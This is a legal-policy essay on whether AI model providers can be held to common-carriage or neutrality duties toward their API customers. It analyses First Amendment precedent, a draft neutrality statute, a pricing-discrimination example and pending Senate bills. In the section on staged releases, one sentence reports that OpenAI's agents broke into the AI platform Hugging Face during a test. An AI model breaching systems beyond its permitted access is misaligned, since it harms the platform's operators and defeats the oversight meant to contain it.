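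Reid (2024) argues in *Uncommon Carriage* that the analogy to common carriers does more harm than good. After studying telecommunications regulation since the Civil War, he concluded that common-carriage law is a set of separate regimes for particular technologies, not a single body of law. He would ask which companies a law covers, what it requires them to do, and whether the First Amendment allows it, and answer each question without relying on the common-carrier label.

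Ray's account is the most useful to a judge who has no statute to apply, because a judge can't simply invent a list of duties for a new industry. It is also the least favorable to the email firm. Reid's approach suits a legislature better. The firm needs a rule against arbitrary account closures, and a state could write one without regulating the provider's prices or choice of training data.

Thomas also mentioned public accommodation laws, which apply to hotels, shops and other businesses that serve the public without carrying anything. A model provider fits that description more easily than it fits common carriage. But these laws usually ban discrimination on listed grounds such as race and religion, and a few places add political affiliation. They wouldn't help a firm that lost its account because of its line of business or because the provider planned a competing product.

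### Whether a duty to serve compels speech

Common carriers keep their First Amendment rights. A telephone company can send its opinions with its bills and doesn't have to include anyone else's. In 1996 Justice Thomas wrote that calling a cable rule common carriage "has no real First Amendment consequences", and Yoo quotes this line against the argument Thomas made 25 years later. So if a state ordered a model provider to serve everyone, a court would still have to consider how the order affected the provider's own speech.

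The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms remove or demote users' posts, and Texas banned decisions based on a post's viewpoint. The states defended their laws partly by arguing that platforms resemble common carriers. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law and another upheld the Texas law. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had considered everything the laws covered, such as direct messages.

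Justice Kagan's majority opinion also explained that an order to carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the company is engaged in its own expression and the order would alter or disrupt it. Facebook's News Feed meets that condition because Facebook selects and ranks posts by its own standards, even though it lets most posts through. Kagan added that a state can't interfere with private speech merely to get a better balance of opinions. The majority did not address common carriage, and Justices Alito and Thomas criticized the omission.

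An order to restore the email firm's account would probably pass this test. The provider would go on training and filtering its model as before. Restoring the account wouldn't change what other customers see, because they don't share a feed and the firm's drafts go only to the firm. Volokh relies on cases in which the Supreme Court let California require a shopping centre to admit leafleters, and let Congress press universities to admit military recruiters. An API customer is even less likely than a leafleter or recruiter to disturb the owner's message, because people who receive the firm's emails usually don't know which model drafted them.

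A duty to answer without refusing is different, because it would make the provider's model write things the provider has decided it shouldn't. The Supreme Court addressed a similar question in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), holding that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The designer was willing to take gay customers for other work, so the decision protects a refusal to create a particular message but gives much less support to a provider that won't deal with a particular customer.

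This precedent would help a provider only if the model's replies were the provider's speech, a question courts have barely begun to consider. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' rights. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a provider that better explains why its model's output is speech might still succeed.

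Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, predict that courts will protect text people create with a language model, but won't treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. On that view, the email firm's drafts are the firm's speech, and the provider is more like a typewriter maker. A law against refusals would then interfere less with the provider's expression.

The provider could reply that it writes the rules on what its model will and won't do, just as Facebook writes its community standards. How far a court accepts this might depend on how closely the model's refusals follow those rules. According to EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, four justices in *Moody* suggested that decisions by opaque algorithms may get less protection than human editorial choices. A refusal that the provider deliberately trained into the model, such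 as refusing to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, is easier to trace to a human decision than one that surprises the provider's own staff.

A provider that claimed the replies as its own speech to defeat an access law would also find it harder to use section 230's protection when someone sued over a harmful answer. Losing the First Amendment argument wouldn't make the provider a common carrier, because a model that writes something new isn't carrying a message, whether or not the Constitution protects what it writes.

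The law's purpose would also matter. Texas lost its argument because it wanted to change the mix of opinions on the platforms. A rule that stopped providers from cutting off their competitors would have an economic purpose, and courts are more tolerant of such rules even when they affect speech. In *Turner Broadcasting*, the usual example, cable companies challenged a federal requirement to carry local television stations. Brookings' *Justice Thomas sends a message on social media regulation* notes that Thomas relied on that case in 2021. But Yoo stresses that the Supreme Court's reasoning depended on the cable company's physical control of the wire into the home. Model providers have no such control, since the email firm can reach a rival provider over the same broadband line.

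Separating access from output leaves a gap providers could exploit. Suppose a state barred providers from closing a lawful gun shop's account but let them decide what their models write. A provider that disliked the gun trade could keep the account open but train its model to decline every request about guns, or set stricter filters for that one account. The stricter filters would be easier to forbid, because a state could require the same filters for similar customers and still let the provider decide what its model refuses to write.

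## Neutrality rules written for model providers

A legislature that wants the email firm to keep its account can create a duty in a new statute and specify which companies owe it, without showing that a model carries messages. Such a duty, usually called a neutrality rule, would require a model provider to treat similarly situated customers alike.

### Where the idea came from

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) laid much of the groundwork for these rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The two law professors divided the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and found that a few companies dominate much of what applications depend on. Several of these companies also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. They looked at how American law has treated railways, telephone networks and other businesses that many others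 rely on, rather than trying to fit AI into the 1996 definitions.

One old remedy is to keep the supplier out of its customers' line of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Another remedy lets the supplier stay in both businesses, provided it treats outside customers no worse than its own operations. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to see which businesses a company is in. To enforce equal treatment, the regulator has to monitor prices and service or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they can't do without. They think separation would be most useful for cloud computing, and that equal-treatment rules could apply to models and their APIs, among other places.

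In January 2026 Ramzanali and Rajan proposed an equal-treatment rule for model providers alone, and compared it to the net neutrality rule that the law professor Tim Wu suggested for broadband in 2003. That May, Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it moved broadband into Title II in 2015, put the case to a wider audience in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They pointed out that nine in ten companies in a 2025 class at the startup programme Y Combinator were built around AI, and that nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

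In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026) brought the idea of neutrality rules for model providers to a Senate subcommittee on July 30. He said that Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in its 1846 bylaws that "the first to come shall be first served", and that New York wrote the principle into law two years later. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph statute to telephones by adding "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph.

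This history shows that legislatures can quickly extend an old duty to a new technology. It is weaker evidence that they should do so for AI, because telegraph and telephone companies carried their customers' own words. Ramzanali also made a better argument, based on conflicts of interest. A provider that both supplies startups and competes with them has a reason to treat them badly, whichever company is ahead.

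### The model statute

Ramzanali and Rajan's report ends with a draft statute. Its general rule, modelled on section 202(a), forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges, practices and services. For APIs, the draft defines charges to include discounts and free trials, and practices to include speed, rate limits, uptime and access to particular versions of a model.

Courts tend to give borrowed statutory language its earlier meaning, so the three-step test from the AT&T cases would probably apply to the draft. But the draft differs from section 202(a) in two important ways.

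Section 202(a) compares "like" services, while the draft compares "similarly situated customers", so a provider would argue about whether the customers are alike. Anthropic could have said that Windsurf, a coding tool OpenAI was about to buy, wasn't in the same position as other coding tools. Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented the Windsurf cut-off, and a court would probably agree, since the rule would have little point otherwise. But the draft only mentions customers' ties to the provider itself. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that a tie to a competitor doesn't make a customer differently situated.

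The draft also omits the last part of section 202(a), which forbids subjecting any person to undue "prejudice or disadvantage". Those words could help someone who isn't a direct customer, such as xAI when Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. Under the draft, xAI would have to argue that Anthropic had discriminated "indirectly".

A separate clause applies the rule to customers that the provider owns, invests in or has partnered with, and to customers that have invested in the provider. It would cover OpenAI's dealings with Harvey. Ramzanali and Wheeler expected SpaceX, which owns xAI, to buy Cursor. After such a purchase, the rule would bar xAI from giving Cursor faster service than other coding tools. Cursor could still steer its users towards xAI's model, because the rule applies only to the model's supplier.

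The clause works less well for the provider's own products. The draft takes its definition of "person" from antitrust law, where the term refers to people and companies, but Anthropic's Claude Code is a product, not a customer. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly want the rule to cover a provider's own uses, so this looks like a gap in the drafting.

The draft then bans five practices outright. A provider may not:

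- bundle a model with a product that the model doesn't need
- favour its affiliates when computing capacity is short
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once
- use private business information from a customer's application to compete with it
- make access to its products depend on one of these practices

None of these bans contains the word "unreasonable", so a provider can't defend a prohibited practice by showing it had a good reason, unless one of the draft's exceptions applies. The bundling ban is the broadest. Read literally, it might stop Google from including its Gemini model in Gmail, or a provider from selling one subscription for a chatbot and a coding tool.

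Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and refusal of service. This is a lighter requirement than the price filing in section 203, because providers could change a price without waiting for a regulator. But the duty to publish "all prices" includes discounts, so it seems to cover privately negotiated ones. In a market with three large sellers, that could weaken price competition, because each would see what the others were offering and have less reason to undercut them.

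The draft covers anyone who uses interstate communications to offer a foundation model, along with the owners of any company that does so. It defines a foundation model as an AI component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which also describes a spam filter. It sets no threshold for size or market share, so a ten-person company that hosts an open-weight model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

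*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a narrower rule. It would apply to a provider only after a regulator found that many products depend on the provider, that its lead over close substitutes has lasted, and that it has moved into major products that compete with its customers. This rule fits the problem better, but the regulator would have to make those findings first, and the provider might contest each one.

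The draft's exceptions allow a provider to obey the law and to refuse companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on sanctions or security lists. The exception for misuse contains a drafting error. It says that nothing in the statute "shall be construed to require" a provider to protect against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity, but Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that a provider *may* protect against it. A court would probably recognize this, and the word "unreasonable" in the general rule leaves room for safety measures anyway.

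| Conduct | Section 202(a), if the API were a telecommunications service | Draft neutrality statute |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the account of a rival's partner | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful, if the partner is "similarly situated" |
| Worse prices or limits for one of two similar customers | Unlawful unless reasonable | Unlawful unless reasonable |
| Favouring the provider's own product | Unclear | Meant to be unlawful, but the wording leaves doubt |
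| Favouring an affiliate when capacity is short | Unlawful unless reasonable | Unlawful |
| Bundling on the same terms for everyone | Probably lawful | Unlawful, unless the model needs the other product |
| Using a customer's private data to compete | Outside the section; section 222 limits it | Unlawful |
| Charging everyone a very high price | Outside the section; section 201 limits it | Lawful |
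| Enforcement | FCC complaints or lawsuits by customers | Congress would have to choose |

Ramzanali and Rajan mention the FTC, the FCC and a possible new digital regulator as enforcers, and say that Congress could also let state attorneys general and private parties sue.

The draft has no counterpart to the duty to serve in section 201, so a provider could close its API to everyone and keep the model for its own products without discriminating between customers. A provider that competes with many of its customers might be tempted to do this.

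### Two customers with different terms

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, make coding tools and buy the same model from the same provider, in the same region and on the same service tier. Each sends 3,000 requests a minute in the 40 busiest hours of the week and 1,000 a minute in the other hours, or about 15 million requests a week. Each may send up to 4,000 requests a minute and pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

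Birch then announces a partnership with the provider's main rival. Nine days later the provider lowers Birch's limit to 2,500 requests a minute and raises the prices Birch pays by 20%, to $3.60 and $18. Alder's terms stay the same.

For a million requests with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens each, Alder pays $9,000 and Birch now pays $10,800. Birch also loses 500 requests in every busy minute, or 1.2 million a week, about 8% of its total. If the provider also refuses 1% of each company's requests because its machines are overloaded, the total refusal rate is 1% for Alder and about 9% for Birch.

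The draft would require the provider to publish its prices, so Birch could easily see that it was paying more than the standard rate. Birch could also count its own refused requests, but not Alder's. A regulator that opened an ordinary test account wouldn't learn much, because the provider had lowered the limit for Birch alone. The regulator would need the provider's logs for both companies.

To make the comparison, Besanson and Celani propose that an auditor repeatedly measure response times, errors and refusals, and compare only requests of the same kind, from the same region and on the same tier. Their example of a warning sign is a gap of more than 15% that lasts for seven days and for which the provider has no documented, objective reason. They devised the test to compare a provider's own products with those of outside customers, but it would also work for two outside customers.

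Suppose that 95% of Alder's requests finish within 4 seconds and 95% of Birch's within 4.2 seconds. That gap is 5%, so the regulator would not object to the difference in speed. The result for refusals depends on whether the 15% limit is a relative difference or a number of percentage points, which Besanson and Celani don't specify. Birch's refusal rate is nine times Alder's but only eight percentage points higher. Using the ratio would make more sense, together with a minimum, because hardly anyone would notice a refusal rate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

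The regulator would then ask the provider to explain the gap. If the provider had run out of chips and lowered the limit for every customer without a long-term contract, that would be rationing. If Alder had promised to spend a certain amount over a year and Birch had turned down the same offer, Alder's lower price would be an ordinary discount. Evidence that the rival was using Birch to collect the model's answers and train on them might justify a lower limit, but wouldn't obviously justify a higher price.

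In this example, the provider changed only one customer's terms, nine days after the announcement. Unless it had records from before then that showed another reason, the regulator should order it to restore the old limit and refund $1,800 per million requests. The FCC would probably reach the same result under section 202(a), but it might take much longer, so Besanson and Celani want temporary orders while a case is pending and penalties tied to the provider's revenue from running models.

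### Objections

Birch could switch to another model. Ramzanali and Rajan respond with the idea of a "serial monopoly", in which one company leads for a few months after a major release, then another does, and each can exploit its customers while it is ahead. They add that small leads in a fast-moving field can compound into lasting control.

Their own figures don't support that last step very well. OpenAI received about half of spending on model APIs at the end of 2023 but was well behind Anthropic in the latest estimate they cite, so its early lead didn't last. Their argument about short-term harm is stronger, because a startup can lose its users much faster than a new leader can emerge.

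Lawrence drew lessons from the telephone industry that help both sides. Several mobile networks compete in the United States even though each costs billions to build, and he thinks competition, not a duty to share facilities, led them to keep upgrading. But for decades AT&T used its control of local lines to keep rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. In 1982 its local companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer. In 1986, after the break-up had separated them from AT&T, they bought 58% from it. This is good evidence that a supplier can hold back competition in related markets, but the remedy was separation, so the example doesn't show that a neutrality rule would have worked as well.

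Scarce computing capacity is a harder problem, because a provider that can't serve everyone has to put some customers behind others. Supporters of neutrality see this as a reason for the rule. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation that found a large cloud company had put a startup's chip orders behind those of an AI developer it had partnered with. Wheeler (2026), in remarks published by the French telecoms regulator, said that preferential access and opaque pricing, which outsiders find hard to observe, turn computing power into an anticompetitive "moat".

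Even so, the draft goes too far in banning any priority for affiliates when capacity is short. A partner may have paid for the machines in advance. If it had to queue with everyone else, fewer partners would pay for new data centres, and the shortage would last longer. A better rule would let a provider sell reserved capacity to anyone on the same terms, as the D.C. Circuit let AT&T do with its negotiated packages.

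Critics have also attacked rules of this kind for discouraging investment, although the published criticism mostly concerns broader bills. In June 2026 a coalition opposed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a Senate bill on large platforms, telling the Judiciary Committee that it would restrict "overwhelmingly procompetitive behavior" (ITIF, *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S.4746)*, 2026). The coalition also expected the bill to raise costs for startups and slow innovation in AI (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746*, 2026). ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics group, objected that a California platform bill, SB 1074, confuses harm to particular competitors with harm to consumers.

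This last criticism also applies to the draft neutrality statute. Birch could win its case even if programmers had five equally good coding tools to choose from. Supporters could answer that nobody knows in advance which startup would have produced something better, but that argument supports protecting startups in general and would justify a great deal of regulation.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether model providers should face neutrality rules. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that sells fine-tuning and inference to two competing firms, each of which decides how much to spend on improving its version of the model. In this model, policies that increase price competition between the firms help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. When these costs are lower, price cuts leave the firms too little incentive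 to improve their products. Policies that increase competition on quality always help consumers, but they raise the provider's profits and lower the two firms' profits.

The provider in this model doesn't discriminate and has no product of its own, so the results don't test neutrality. They do cast doubt on the assumption that more competition among applications always improves them. Qian and colleagues also found that policies promoting price competition may stop working as computing gets cheaper.

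The draft would also cause trouble for staged releases, which Title II would largely leave alone. It applies even before a model goes on general sale, and it lists "version availability" among the practices that a provider must not use to discriminate. A company left out of an early release could complain immediately, and the provider would have to defend its choice of partners. Ramzanali himself called for mandatory government testing of models before deployment, in Senate testimony just after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Congress could create a time-limited exemption for early releases made for testing.

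The objection I find hardest to answer is that it is difficult to prove two customers get the same quality. A provider could quietly give Birch a cheaper, compressed version of the model, or apply stricter filters to its requests. To check, a regulator might send the same 500 programming tasks through both companies' accounts. If the model normally solves about 70% of such tasks, chance alone would often produce a gap of three percentage points between the two scores, so the regulator would need several thousand tasks to detect a deliberate difference of that size. The provider might also replace the model before the dispute over the result was settled.

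A provider's own products may also be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same data centre as the model or sharing saved computations with it. Besanson and Celani accept this and would act only on gaps that remain after the auditor has allowed for these reasons. Records would help more than outside tests. If providers had to log which model version and filters they used for each account, an auditor could compare two customers without inferring the difference from the answers they receive.

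Separating models from applications would avoid most of these measurements. In March 2026 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator included a "Glass-Steagall for AI" in *After the AI Crash*, a list of reforms for Congress to consider if AI investment collapses. The name refers to the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. But separation could force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT and Anthropic to give up Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler don't want that. They think it is fine for providers to build applications, as long as they don't use their models to hold back competing applications.

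### Other routes, and the bills in Congress

Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute to the other routes they considered. They expect that an FTC rule against unfair competition by model providers would be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal court in Texas set aside the FTC's ban on most non-compete agreements because it found that the agency had no power to write rules against unfair competition. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Congress could remove this uncertainty by defining discrimination between API customers as unfair competition.

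A court could also order a provider to be neutral as a remedy in an antitrust case. That would take years and bind one provider at a time. Courts have also been reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals since the Verizon decision of 2004.

Ramzanali and Rajan have little faith in voluntary commitments, because providers have no reason to make them without pressure from policymakers. It might still be worth having a provider promise to give 60 days' notice before closing an account, and not to consider who is acquiring the customer. If the provider made this promise publicly and broke it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

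Ramzanali and Wheeler add state legislatures to the list. California's net neutrality law is a precedent, though providers would surely argue that federal law preempts a state neutrality rule for AI. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act stops designated platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

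No bill introduced in Congress by December 2026 appears to require model providers to treat their API customers alike. Two Senate bills come close.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill that the coalition opposed, U.S. Congress' *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), on June 10. According to the sponsors' fact sheet, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, it would stop covered platforms from unfairly favouring their own products and from using business customers' private data to copy them. But it covers only companies with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and a reach of about a third of American households or users. Ramzanali and Wheeler put all payments for access to foundation models at a little over $37 billion in 2025. Google is large enough to qualify because of its other businesses,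 but a company that mainly sells AI models probably isn't, so the bill would not have helped Windsurf.

It also wouldn't let customers sue. Birch would have to persuade the Justice Department, the FTC or a state attorney general to take its case. The sponsors say the government could win only if the conduct materially harmed competition, but the coalition says the bill doesn't require proof of any harm to competition.

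Senator Mark Warner introduced the other bill, the AI AGENT Act (U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026), on July 21. It would require large online platforms to give access to AI agents that act for their users, such as by shopping for them. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million US customers and required them to give outside agents access "functionally equivalent" to what their own agents get. Model providers could benefit because they make such agents. A provider with a popular chatbot might also count as a large platform, but it would owe the duty to its users' agents, not to API customers like Birch.

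Warner's bill contains some enforcement rules that Ramzanali and Rajan's draft lacks. A platform that refused an agent would have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the decision would be open to administrative review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft also made it illegal for a platform to change its interface or terms to shut out an authorised agent. A neutrality statute could borrow the reporting duty, so a provider that lowered Birch's limit would have to give its reason at the time, before it knew whether Birch would complain.
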